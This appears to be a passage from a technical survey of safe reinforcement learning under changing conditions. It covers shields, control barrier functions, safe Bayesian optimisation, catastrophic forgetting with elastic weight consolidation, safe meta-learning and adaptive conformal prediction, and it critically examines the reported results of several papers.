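One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. At low levels, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again. Even this small problem leads to a game with 602 states.

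A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or it can replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it. If the shield corrects the learner's choices, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The shield's safety guarantee does not depend on how well the learner is trained, which is especially useful in a changing environment, where the learner's policy is often outdated.

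The shield does depend on its model of the environment. Suppose a new pump raises the maximum inflow to 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, but this can now add 9 litres and flood the tank, so the threshold should be 90. The construction also counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the system, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. After such an observation, the shield allows every action, so an engineer should connect these observations to an alarm. If the new pump is foreseeable, it is better to build the shield for 3 litres per second from the start and accept the lower threshold.

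### Control barrier functions

A finite game suits a valve better than a robot, whose position and speed vary continuously. Engineers often describe a robot's safety with a function h(x) of its state x, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a required gap. The state is acceptable if h(x) ≥ 0. Let the state change at the rate ẋ = f(x, u), where u is the control input. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every acceptable state, some available input satisfies

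∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −κ h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and κ is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces κh with any function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero.) If κ is 0.5 per second, a robot with 20 metres to spare is allowed to lose up to 10 metres per second. With 4 metres to spare, it is allowed to lose up to 2 metres per second, and with nothing to spare it must not lose any. As long as the inputs satisfy this inequality, h can approach zero but never becomes negative.

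If the obstacle moves or the limit changes, h also depends on time:

∂h/∂t + ∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −κ h(x, t)

The added term is how fast h changes when the robot stands still. If an obstacle approaches at 3 metres per second, this term is −3. The robot must then retreat at at least 1 metre per second if it has 4 metres to spare, and at least 3 if it has nothing to spare. If its top speed is 2 metres per second, no input satisfies the inequality once h falls below 2 metres, and an obstacle that keeps coming will eventually break the limit.

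*Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances* (2025) identifies such input limits as a major difficulty for changing constraints. Its method determines in advance the maximum rate at which the constraint may change, which for the robot would be 2 metres per second. In *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025) split the barrier function into a fixed part, which reflects what the system can physically do, and a part that varies with time. They derive conditions under which the combination is still a valid barrier function, so engineers can change the constraint within those conditions without redesigning the fixed part.

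Finding a suitable h is harder than measuring a distance. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, its position is acceptable but a crash is certain. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) uses the term "forward control invariant" for a set of states in which some input can keep the system forever. A valid barrier function must mark out such a set, so for the car it must account for the stopping distance.

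### Tighter limits for uncertain models

A barrier function of this kind needs a reliable f. If the system has to learn part of its model, it can use a stricter limit than the real one, with a margin that covers the model's possible error.

Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, assume that the controller knows how its actions move the system but not how large the random disturbances are. It estimates them while it operates. At each step, an ordinary controller proposes an action, and the safety layer chooses the closest action whose predicted result stays below the tightened limit. For a single variable with disturbances that average zero, the margin is

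e = σ̂ √( t / ((t − 2) δ) )

where σ̂ is the standard deviation estimated from t observations and δ is the allowed probability of a breach at the next step. With δ at 5 per cent, the margin is 6.3 standard deviations after 4 observations and 5.0 after 10, and it approaches 4.5. (Groups with less data therefore get wider margins, which can become a fairness problem.) Normally distributed disturbances would require only about 1.6 if the controller knew their true size. A sharper inequality in the same paper brings the long-run margin down to 2.7.

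The limits may change over time if the controller knows them, but the basic formula assumes that the distribution of the disturbances stays the same. If that distribution changes, old data make the margin too narrow. Suppose the standard deviation doubles after 1,000 observations. With the sharper margin, a controller operating exactly at the tightened limit then breaches the real limit in about 9 per cent of steps. After 100 more observations, it still does so in about 6 per cent, because the old data dominate the estimate. The original, cruder margin would still be wide enough, though only by accident.

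The guarantee also applies to each step separately. If it allows a 5 per cent chance of a breach at each step, a run of 100 steps could contain five breaches on average.

### Searching for better options while the safe region moves

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, an algorithm that accounts for drift in its safety margin. It is a form of safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best option without trying unsafe ones. TVSafeOpt models rewards and safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every option, including untried ones. An earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, starts with a few options known to be safe and gradually adds neighbours that must also be safe, but it assumes that safe options remain safe.

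Let c(x, t) be the slack below the limit for option x at time t. TVSafeOpt needs to know that the slack changes by at most Lₓ per unit of distance between options and by at most L per time step. At each step, it does the following:

1. Widen the previous confidence interval for each option's slack by L in both directions.
2. Keep only the part that overlaps with the Gaussian process's new interval.
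3. Certify option x′ if some option x in the previous safe set satisfies

(lower bound for x) − Lₓ × (distance from x to x′) − L ≥ 0

In the hospital, the 10 mg dose has at least 6 points of slack, Lₓ is 0.2 and L is 1. TVSafeOpt would certify doses up to 35 mg, since 5 points of slack remain after subtracting 1 point for drift. Without new data, the lower bound would fall by 1 point a week. After five weeks only the 10 mg dose would still qualify, and after six weeks none would. New measurements counteract this by narrowing the interval.

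Under these assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent, every option the algorithm certifies during the whole run is safe. This is stronger than a separate 95 per cent guarantee for each step. They can guarantee a near-optimal reward only if the environment stops changing for long enough.

In a synthetic test by Li and colleagues, the safe region moved back and forth, so even the starting option was sometimes unsafe. TVSafeOpt dropped it at those times, while SafeOpt kept it. They also simulated a station with three gas compressors, where TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9 per cent fewer unsafe options than SafeOpt's. However, TVSafeOpt's sets covered 40.0 per cent less of the truly safe region, and its cumulative regret was 74.9 per cent higher.

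A reduction of 73.9 per cent still leaves some unsafe options in the certified set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Lₓ and L are hard to estimate, and their experimental details include a practical version that certifies any option whose lower bound is at least zero. The safety theorem applies to the version that subtracts both constants.

### From recognising change to forecasting it

An agent can use a less cautious margin if it can identify its current conditions. In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) had an agent infer these conditions from data in the current episode. They assumed that conditions change only between episodes and that the agent is told which states are safe, but not how its actions lead to them. The agent predicts its next state with a fixed model of normal conditions plus a correction inferred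 from recent data. Its planner samples many action sequences and heavily penalises those that look unsafe. It also penalises sequences for which the fixed model alone predicts danger, which protects the agent while the correction is still unreliable.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a cart that had to swing up a pole of varying length and mass, and on a simulated robot that had to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient. Also checking the fixed model clearly reduced violations, especially early in training, but did not eliminate them. On the pole task, violations were most common when the pole and cart differed most from those in the fixed model. The robot had the most trouble when the patient's head moved forward quickly.

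Recognising a change is little help if there is no time left to respond. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, therefore adds forecasts. His system, LILAC+, is a safety layer around a learning agent. It estimates the current context, such as the density of traffic, predicts how it will develop, and imposes three types of constraint:

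- Context-based constraints adapt thresholds such as the following distance to current and predicted conditions.
- Adaptation-speed constraints tighten the thresholds if conditions are likely to change faster than the agent can adapt.
- Soft-to-hard constraints turn what remains of a total cost budget into a limit for the next step.

For the adaptation-speed constraints, LILAC+ divides the required speed by the available speed. The required speed is the distance between the current and the predicted context, divided by the number of steps in the forecast. LILAC+ estimates the available speed from the largest recent change after which the agent returned to allowed actions without using the fallback. A ratio above 1 means that the agent may not keep up. The ratio also affects the limit for the next step:

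step limit = (remaining budget / remaining steps) / (1 + a × predicted risk + b × max(0, ratio − 1))

where a and b are weights. If the hospital has 6 expected reactions left in its budget for 100 patients, the basic limit is 0.06 per patient. If the two penalty terms in the denominator are 0.5 each, the limit drops to 0.03.

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on merge-v0, a simulated driving task in which a car joins a motorway. Traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise changed during the test. The results are averages over 30 runs:

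| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints prevent 97 per cent of the violations. Adaptive constraints prevent two thirds of the rest and reduce the reward by another 8 per cent. A stricter fixed constraint might achieve something similar, but the experiment did not include one. LILAC+'s average clearance from other vehicles was slightly smaller than with fixed constraints, which is some evidence that it does more than keep a greater distance everywhere.

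The test was easier than real driving because LILAC+'s detector reads the context directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer from other drivers' behaviour how aggressive they are. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the system works when its estimates are wrong. LILAC+ was also compared with only two baselines, one with no constraints and one with fixed constraints, so it is unclear whether it is better than other adaptive methods.

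In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy's agent instead infers the context from observed movements. It forecasts a set of plausible contexts, using a conformal method to set the size of this set from past forecast errors. It accepts a plan only if the predicted clearance is sufficient in the worst of these contexts. On merge-v0 with frequent changes, the collision rate was 17.52 per cent without protection, 6.72 per cent with a fixed constraint and 2.74 per cent with a constraint based on the current context. Forecasting without calibration lowered it to 2.03 per cent and the full method lowered it to 0.21 per cent, so most of the improvement over the current-context constraint came with the allowance for forecast errors.

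The evidence that this method works on other roads is less clear. For a highway layout outside the main test, the paper reports average collision rates of 11.76 per cent without protection and 0.34 per cent with it. These figures match the averages of its merge-v0 results, but its summary gives different figures for merge-v0. Some rows may therefore be mislabelled.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, isolates the question of whether an agent can adapt in time. The system compares the size of a predicted change with changes from which the agent recovered in training. If the predicted change is too large, the system can tighten its shield, penalise risky actions in the reward that the agent learns from, or do both. The violation rates on merge-v0, in per cent, were:

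| Method | 1,000 steps after a change | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Shield only | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Both | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The shield alone was better than the combination on two of the three measures. The combination's advantage just after a change is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. This measure also doesn't isolate recovery from a single change, because conditions had a 50 per cent chance of changing at every step, which meant about 500 further changes in each window of 1,000 steps. The paper reports no task rewards, so it's unclear how much the extra safety reduced driving performance.

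### When the forecast is wrong

These safety layers check actions against constraints they derive from a forecast. If LILAC+ misclassifies dense traffic as light, it sets a following distance for light traffic, and a dangerous action can pass the check. Tomashevskiy therefore makes the guarantee conditional on accurate detection and prediction, and says it can fail under abrupt changes unlike any the predictor has encountered.

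The paper on forecasted constraints calculates how much uncertainty remains. Over the next n steps, the clearance is sufficient with a probability of at least

1 − α − nq

where α is the probability that the true context lies outside the forecast set and q is the probability that the predicted clearance is too optimistic at a given step. If α is 5 per cent and q is 0.5 per cent, the guarantee for ten steps is 90 per cent. For longer runs, the bound adds up the failure probabilities of successive ten-step blocks. After 100 steps it allows a failure probability of 100 per cent and guarantees nothing, however well the system may perform in practice.

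A fixed bound on the rate of change can be wrong too. If a mutation raises the risk of the hospital's 10 mg dose from 4 to 12 per cent in a week, TVSafeOpt may still certify the dose, because L allows for a change of only 1 percentage point. New data can expose the error. If the Gaussian process's new interval doesn't overlap with the widened old one, at least one assumption has very probably failed. But if reactions take a week to appear, all patients treated that week will already have faced the higher risk.

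### When no action is admissible

Even with a correct forecast, every available action may fail the safety check. The methods respond to this in very different ways:

| Method | Response |
|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Cannot occur if the system starts in a safe state and the model is correct |
| Li and colleagues | Stop the algorithm |
| Farokhi and colleagues | Raise the allowed breach probability δ until some action passes |
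| Chen and colleagues | Carry out the plan with the best score after penalties |
| Tomashevskiy | Carry out a cautious fallback, such as braking in lane |

Stopping the algorithm is reasonable if the machine can be idle, but a patient with an infection still needs treatment, so a doctor has to choose it. Raising δ keeps the system running with a weaker guarantee, and operators need to know when this happens. Farokhi and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest δ that works, which at least gives operators a figure for the risk they are accepting.

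Braking is a poor fallback if a lorry is close behind. Tomashevskiy's probability bound applies only when the filter finds a plan that passes, so it does not cover the braking. A fallback needs its own evidence of safety, and this evidence can also become outdated. Engineers can track the time left by dividing the fallback's slack by the maximum rate of change. For the 10 mg dose, 6 points of slack at 1 point a week give the hospital six weeks to collect new data or find another treatment. If the fallback is a learned policy, later training may erase it sooner.

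## Does a safe agent stay safe after it adapts to new conditions?

An agent that adapts to new conditions can lose the behaviour that kept it safe under the old ones. The loss does no harm until the old conditions return. Suppose a winter strain makes the strong dose dangerous for patients with weak kidneys, and the hospital's software learns to give them the standard dose. In summer, a different strain makes the strong dose the better choice for everyone, and the software adapts. When the winter strain comes back, the first patients with weak kidneys get the strong dose, even though the software learned to avoid this the previous winter.

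### Catastrophic forgetting

This abrupt loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) explains that it happens because training on a second task changes weights that the first task depends on. Mixing data from all tasks during training prevents it, but the amount of stored data then grows with the number of tasks. A safety layer outside the policy, such as LILAC+, avoids part of the problem because training the policy does not overwrite the layer's rules.

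Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes important weights harder to change. While the network learns a new task, it minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (w/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ\* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, and w sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. For a policy, it is the average over N recorded decisions of

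( ∂ log π(aₙ | sₙ) / ∂θᵢ )²

so a weight is important if a small change to it would strongly affect the probability of the actions the agent took. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and important weights have stiffer springs. If w is 10, moving a weight with an importance of 8 by 0.1 costs 0.4. Moving a weight with an importance of 0.02 by the same distance costs 0.001, so the network does most of its new learning with weights of the second kind.

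Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Networks trained the ordinary way forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task. EWC reduced the forgetting and still allowed the network to learn new tasks. On sets of ten Atari games, where human-level play in every game would score 10, an agent without EWC stayed below 1 and never learned more than one game at a time. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title. They also found much less forgetting with EWC than with ordinary training, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

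EWC does not make an agent safe. Fᵢ measures how much a weight matters to the old behaviour, so EWC protects that behaviour even if it was dangerous. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports this problem in simulated robots, where an agent with EWC forgot less than one trained with a safety constraint but violated the constraint heavily.

### Three tests with simulated robots

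Coursey and colleagues followed this up with a larger study, in which an agent must maximise its reward on the current task under two conditions. Its reward on each earlier task must stay within a tolerance ε of the best it had reached on that task, and its expected cost must stay within the limit on every task so far, including the current one.

They built three benchmarks:

- **Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity.** A two-legged running robot loses its front or back leg and later gets it back. The condition changes every million steps, through eight stages. Each step above 3.21 metres per second has a cost of 1.
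- **Damaged Ant Velocity.** A four-legged robot loses its two front or two back legs on the same schedule. The speed limit is 2.62 metres per second.
- **Safe Continual World.** A robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. The task changes every 2 million steps. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost at each step is its tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lies flat.

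The agent has information about when the task changes. The constraints are soft, meaning they limit only the expected cost. Coursey and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds.

The baseline is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores costs. Three methods add a cost limit. PPO-Lag uses a dual variable, and CPPO-PID adjusts that variable with a controller meant to react faster, so it should lag less after a shift. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the limit into each policy update. The continual-learning methods are PPO with EWC and experience replay, which fills half of each training batch with old data.

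Coursey and colleagues also propose two variants of EWC. **Safe EWC** subtracts the cost from the reward:

r(s, a) − 5 c(s, a)

At 4 metres per second, the HalfCheetah robot earns about 4 points per step but now loses 5, so it scores higher just below the limit. **CF-EWC** (Cost-Fisher EWC) changes the importance Fᵢ rather than the reward. It multiplies each decision's contribution to Fᵢ by 1/(1 + cₙ), where cₙ is the cost at that step, so the weights that led to high-cost decisions become easier to change.

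The results on HalfCheetah were:

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,078.8 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 ± 2,759.2 |
| CPO | 1,536.3 | 0.588 | 495.5 ± 109.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,553.5 | 0.284 | 830.6 ± 453.3 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,487.8 | 0.242 | 576.5 ± 280.5 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,036.6 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |
| Experience replay | 504.9 | 0.173 | 666.7 ± 1,181.9 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631.3 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
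| CF-EWC | 2,067.1 | 0.221 | 6,293.5 ± 3,416.7 |

Total cost is the sum of costs recorded during training, divided by the number of visits to a task. Forgetting is the share of the reward gained through training that the agent loses between the end of one visit and the start of the next. CPO lost about 59 per cent of its gains between visits, and Safe EWC lost 18 per cent. Experience replay forgot least, but it had learned little, and it ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

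CF-EWC hardly reduced the cost. It makes unsafe behavior easier to overwrite but does not train the agent to replace it. The discount is also mild here, because a step above the speed limit has a cost of 1 and still counts half as much as a safe step.

### Do safe methods forget more?

Coursey and colleagues conclude that current safe methods tend to forget heavily. Their own figures for forgetting support this only for CPO:

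| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Continual World |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 0.022 | 0.440 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 0.303 | 0.560 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.284 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.242 | 0.013 | −0.618 |

CPPO-PID and PPO-Lag both forgot less than PPO on Ant. On HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID forgot as much as PPO, and PPO-Lag forgot slightly more. The low forgetting values for Continual World mean little, because PPO-Lag completed only 12 per cent of its attempts there and CPPO-PID 1 per cent, so they had almost nothing to forget. The value of −0.618 comes from dividing a change of about one percentage point by a similarly small gain.

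It is also unclear whether CPO forgets more because of its safety constraint. Unlike the other algorithms, CPO builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and Coursey and colleagues did not test TRPO without a constraint. They suggest that TRPO may explain why CPO learns faster on Ant and transfers less from one task to the next.

These figures measure forgotten reward, and an agent can lose reward without becoming less safe. The cost curves are more direct evidence about safety. CPO's violations jumped when the arm in Continual World switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed, and they jumped again the second time the button task came round. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as forgetting the safety constraint. That is plausible for the second jump, but the first may have happened because an arm in the wrong place for a new task tends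 to hit things.

### How good is Safe EWC?

On HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest average cost, but its standard deviation is larger than its mean. Splitting the costs by the robot's condition shows where the variation comes from:

| Robot | CPO | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 832 ± 89 | 433 ± 138 |
| Front leg missing | 39 ± 39 | 359 ± 613 |
| Back leg missing | 615 ± 201 | 387 ± 607 |

Safe EWC was clearly better on the intact robot, but with the front leg missing, its average cost was nine times CPO's. That average was 359 with a standard deviation of 613, roughly what one run near 1,500 and four runs below 100 would produce. Safe EWC may therefore usually work well and occasionally fail badly, but five seeds are too few to tell how often. The evidence from Ant is stronger. Safe EWC's total cost there was 312.4 ± 65.5, against 800.6 ± 83.1 for CPPO-PID, the next best, and its cost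 was lower in all three conditions. However, its forgetting was 0.051, higher than PPO's.

In Continual World, Safe EWC succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts, compared with 89 per cent for PPO. Its average cost was much lower, at 25,014 against 112,210, but not on the task it completed most often:

| Task | PPO: success | PPO: cost | Safe EWC: success | Safe EWC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | 90% | 289,831 | 3% | 16,750 |
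| Button | 100% | 4,296 | 39% | 42,172 |
| Drawer | 77% | 42,504 | 0% | 16,121 |

On the button task, Safe EWC's cost was almost ten times that of PPO, which has no safety mechanism at all. Its savings came from the two tasks that it almost never completed. An arm that achieves nothing may also leave the mug alone, so the low average is weak evidence that Safe EWC preserves careful behaviour. (PPO's average is uncertain too, with a standard deviation of 245,724.)

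The cost limit may have made this benchmark harder than intended. Coursey and colleagues set it to 25 for CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable. But these methods normally limit the total cost of an episode, which lasts 500 steps here, so a limit of 25 would allow an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees. This could explain why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID rarely succeeded.

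It is unclear how much EWC itself contributes to Safe EWC. On HalfCheetah, adding EWC to PPO left forgetting at 0.242, and it fell to 0.180 only with the cost penalty as well. The study did not test PPO with the penalty but without EWC, which might have done as well. Another experiment moved the penalty from the reward to the training loss, and its results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, including the standard deviations. This is probably because a recorded cost does not depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss has no effect on training.

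### Learning a starting policy that adapts safely

Elastic weight consolidation helps when old conditions return. For conditions the agent has never encountered, researchers use meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find a starting policy that needs only a few updates on a new one. Safe meta-learning adds a safety constraint to each task, but its methods differ greatly in what they guarantee while the agent is still adapting.

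The framework of Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, has two levels. Within each task, an algorithm improves the reward while the cost limits hold and reduces the cost when one of them doesn't. After M steps it returns a policy π̂. The outer level then uses this policy to choose a better starting policy and step size α for the next task. This helps because the excess cost of π̂ is at most

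(2 / αM) × (distance from the starting policy to the best policy) + α × constant

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Over T tasks, Khattar and colleagues bound the average excess:

(1/T) Σₜ [ Cₜ(π̂ₜ) − dₜ ]

Like cumulative violation, this average lets tasks below the limit offset tasks above it. It also includes only the policy at the end of each task, so it does not bound reactions among patients treated during the M steps of adaptation.

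Apart from estimation errors, the bound scales as √(1/√T + D²) / √M, where T is the number of tasks and D² measures how far the tasks' policies are from the best common starting policy. If D² is 0.25, going from 16 tasks to 10,000 reduces the bound by only 28 per cent. Experience with other tasks therefore helps most when the tasks are similar.

In simulations, the starting policy from Khattar and colleagues' method reduced violations faster than other starting policies. On one task, swinging up a two-link arm, an agent that started with a policy from another task earned a high reward but failed to satisfy both constraints. Khattar and colleagues suggest that their framework could also limit fairness violations averaged over tasks. They caution that a deployment would need extra safeguards against early violations, which can mean real discrimination.

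### Safety during the adaptation itself

Later methods address safety during adaptation. Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning*, mask the policy to make unsafe actions very unlikely at all times. This "all-time safety" still leaves a small risk at each step, which adds up over a long run.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee that every policy the agent uses while adapting meets the expected-cost limit. The starting policy must be safe on every task in the training distribution. Each update then produces a policy that is also safe and earns at least as much reward as the one before. Their method recalculates the penalty weight at each update, so it doesn't carry over a weight from the old conditions after a shift.

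This strict guarantee lowers the reward the agent can expect. Suppose the margin in Xu and Zhu's theorem is 2 reactions per 100 patients and the limit is 10. If the hospital insists on at most 10, the theorem guarantees reward only relative to the best policy for a limit of 8. If it aims for the best policy for a limit of 10, it has to accept up to 12 reactions. Xu and Zhu also report up to 70 per cent faster training and 50 per cent faster testing than earlier methods.

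Their guarantee assumes that the new task is known, a serious gap that Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. A hospital would need to know the reaction rates for a new strain before treating anyone, but those rates are what it has to learn.

Ni and Kamgarpour drop this assumption. In simulation, where safety violations harm no one, their algorithm collects a near-optimal policy for each of many representative tasks, plus one policy that is safe on all of them. On the real task, it starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others as it gathers evidence about the task. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, every policy it uses meets the expected-cost limit. In a simulated grid world with unknown test tasks, it learned faster than the constrained methods they compared it with and stayed safe while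 exploring.

The crucial requirement is that a single policy be safe on every task with the same feasibility margin ξ. Halving ξ at least quadruples the real-world data required by the bound. The margin can also vanish even when each task has slack on its own. Suppose the strong dose causes reactions in 15 per cent of patients under one strain and 5 per cent under another, while the standard dose does the reverse. With a limit of 10 per cent, each strain has a dose that leaves 5 points of slack. But a hospital that doesn't know which strain it faces can meet both limits only by giving each dose to exactly half its patients, which leaves no slack. A quick test to identify the strain would restore the margin. The guarantee also covers only new tasks from the training distribution, and a mutation may produce a strain that nobody simulated.

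A limit on expected cost could still allow high risks for the ten patients with weak kidneys. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) instead requires the agent to satisfy the constraint at every state it visits. The agent learns safe behaviour in an "information space", where each state includes what the agent has observed about the task so far. Whether a dose is acceptable can then depend on those observations. The software might have to withhold the strong dose from a patient with weak kidneys until it has ruled out the winter strain.

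## Can a system's stated uncertainty stay correct as data drift?

A system's stated uncertainty can stay correct on average over a long run if the system finds out how each prediction turned out. It can then widen its prediction ranges after misses and narrow them after hits, which keeps the share of misses close to a target however the data change. Without assumptions about the drift, the system can't give a guarantee for the next single prediction, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes, unless the range includes every possible outcome.

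### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a range with known coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and n calibration cases that the model has never seen. Suppose the hospital's software predicts how many days a patient will stay:

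1. Choose a score that is high when the outcome disagrees with the prediction, such as the difference in days between the actual and the predicted stay.
2. Compute the score of every calibration patient.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted miss rate. This score is the calibration quantile q.
4. For a new patient, include every length of stay whose score would be at most q.

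With 99 calibration patients and α at 10 per cent, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 4 days, a patient with a predicted stay of 10 days gets a range of 6 to 14 days.

The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all 100 errors, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, if no two scores are equal,

1 − α ≤ P(the range contains the outcome) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

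With fewer than nine calibration patients, the position in step 3 would be greater than n, so only an infinite range could guarantee 90 per cent.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but q is then large and the ranges are too wide to be useful. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so coverage can be much lower in one group than in another. It is an average over possible calibration sets too, so coverage with any particular set may fall below the target. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) bounds this effect. With 99 calibration patients, the actual coverage differs from the target by at most 6 percentage points on average, and with 10,000 by about half a point.

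### How drift breaks the guarantee

The argument about positions assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but drifting data are not, because the newest patient is no longer typical of the others.

If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and a new strain doubles their standard deviation, coverage falls from 90 to 59 per cent. Adding new patients to the calibration set raises coverage only slowly. With 1,000 old patients and 100 new ones, coverage for the new strain is 63 per cent.

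Under covariate shift, a hospital can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble its current ones. But it must know the change in p(x) or estimate it very accurately, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Another approach widens the ranges enough to hold for every distribution within a set distance of the old one, but the hospital must choose that distance in advance.

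### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which learns from its misses and needs no model of the shift. It computes each range with a working miss rate α(t) instead of the target α, and updates it after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A lower α(t) gives a wider range. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α(t) stays steady only if about one range in ten misses.

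α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the range becomes infinite, the next outcome is certain to be a hit, and α(t) rises. If it exceeds 1, the range is empty, the next outcome is certain to be a miss, and α(t) falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so α(t) can't go further than γ beyond either end.

The bound on average miscoverage follows directly. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

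α(T+1) = α(1) + γ Σₜ (α − err(t))

and therefore

Σₜ (err(t) − α) = [α(1) − α(T+1)] / γ

Because α(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

[max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ] / (γT)

If α(1) is 0.1, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T, which is about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. The equation before the bound gives a tighter limit on excess misses. Since α(T+1) is never below −0.005, there can be at most (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21 more misses than the target allows, or 121 in total among the first 1,000 patients. The bound alone would allow a miss rate of 28 per cent for those patients, because the 181 applies to the opposite error, in which the ranges are too wide and miss too rarely.

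The dual variable λ in primal-dual learning limits constraint violations in much the same way, but only if some safe policy keeps λ bounded. ACI can always output an infinite range, so its bound needs no assumption about the data.

The adjustment still takes time. Suppose the new strain doubles the errors and the hospital keeps using the old calibration scores. On average, α(t) falls to 0.05 after roughly 37 patients, when coverage is 67 per cent, and to 0.02 after roughly 70, when it is 76 per cent. The correct level is 0.001, which is smaller than a single downward step, so a miss at that level takes α(t) to −0.0035 and the next seven patients get infinite ranges. More recent calibration scores would avoid this, and Gibbs and Candès also recommend refitting the model at each step.

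They tested ACI on stock volatility and on a reconstruction of the 2020 US election night, in which counties reported from east to west. With a fixed miss rate, coverage of the county results dropped sharply each time reporting moved to a new time zone, while ACI stayed close to 90 per cent. They report that ACI did well on all 12 stocks they examined, but show results for four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. ACI's coverage varied much more when the score was the raw error than when they divided the error by the predicted volatility. The stock results are averages over 500 trading days, so a month in which every range missed would lower them by only about 4 percentage points.

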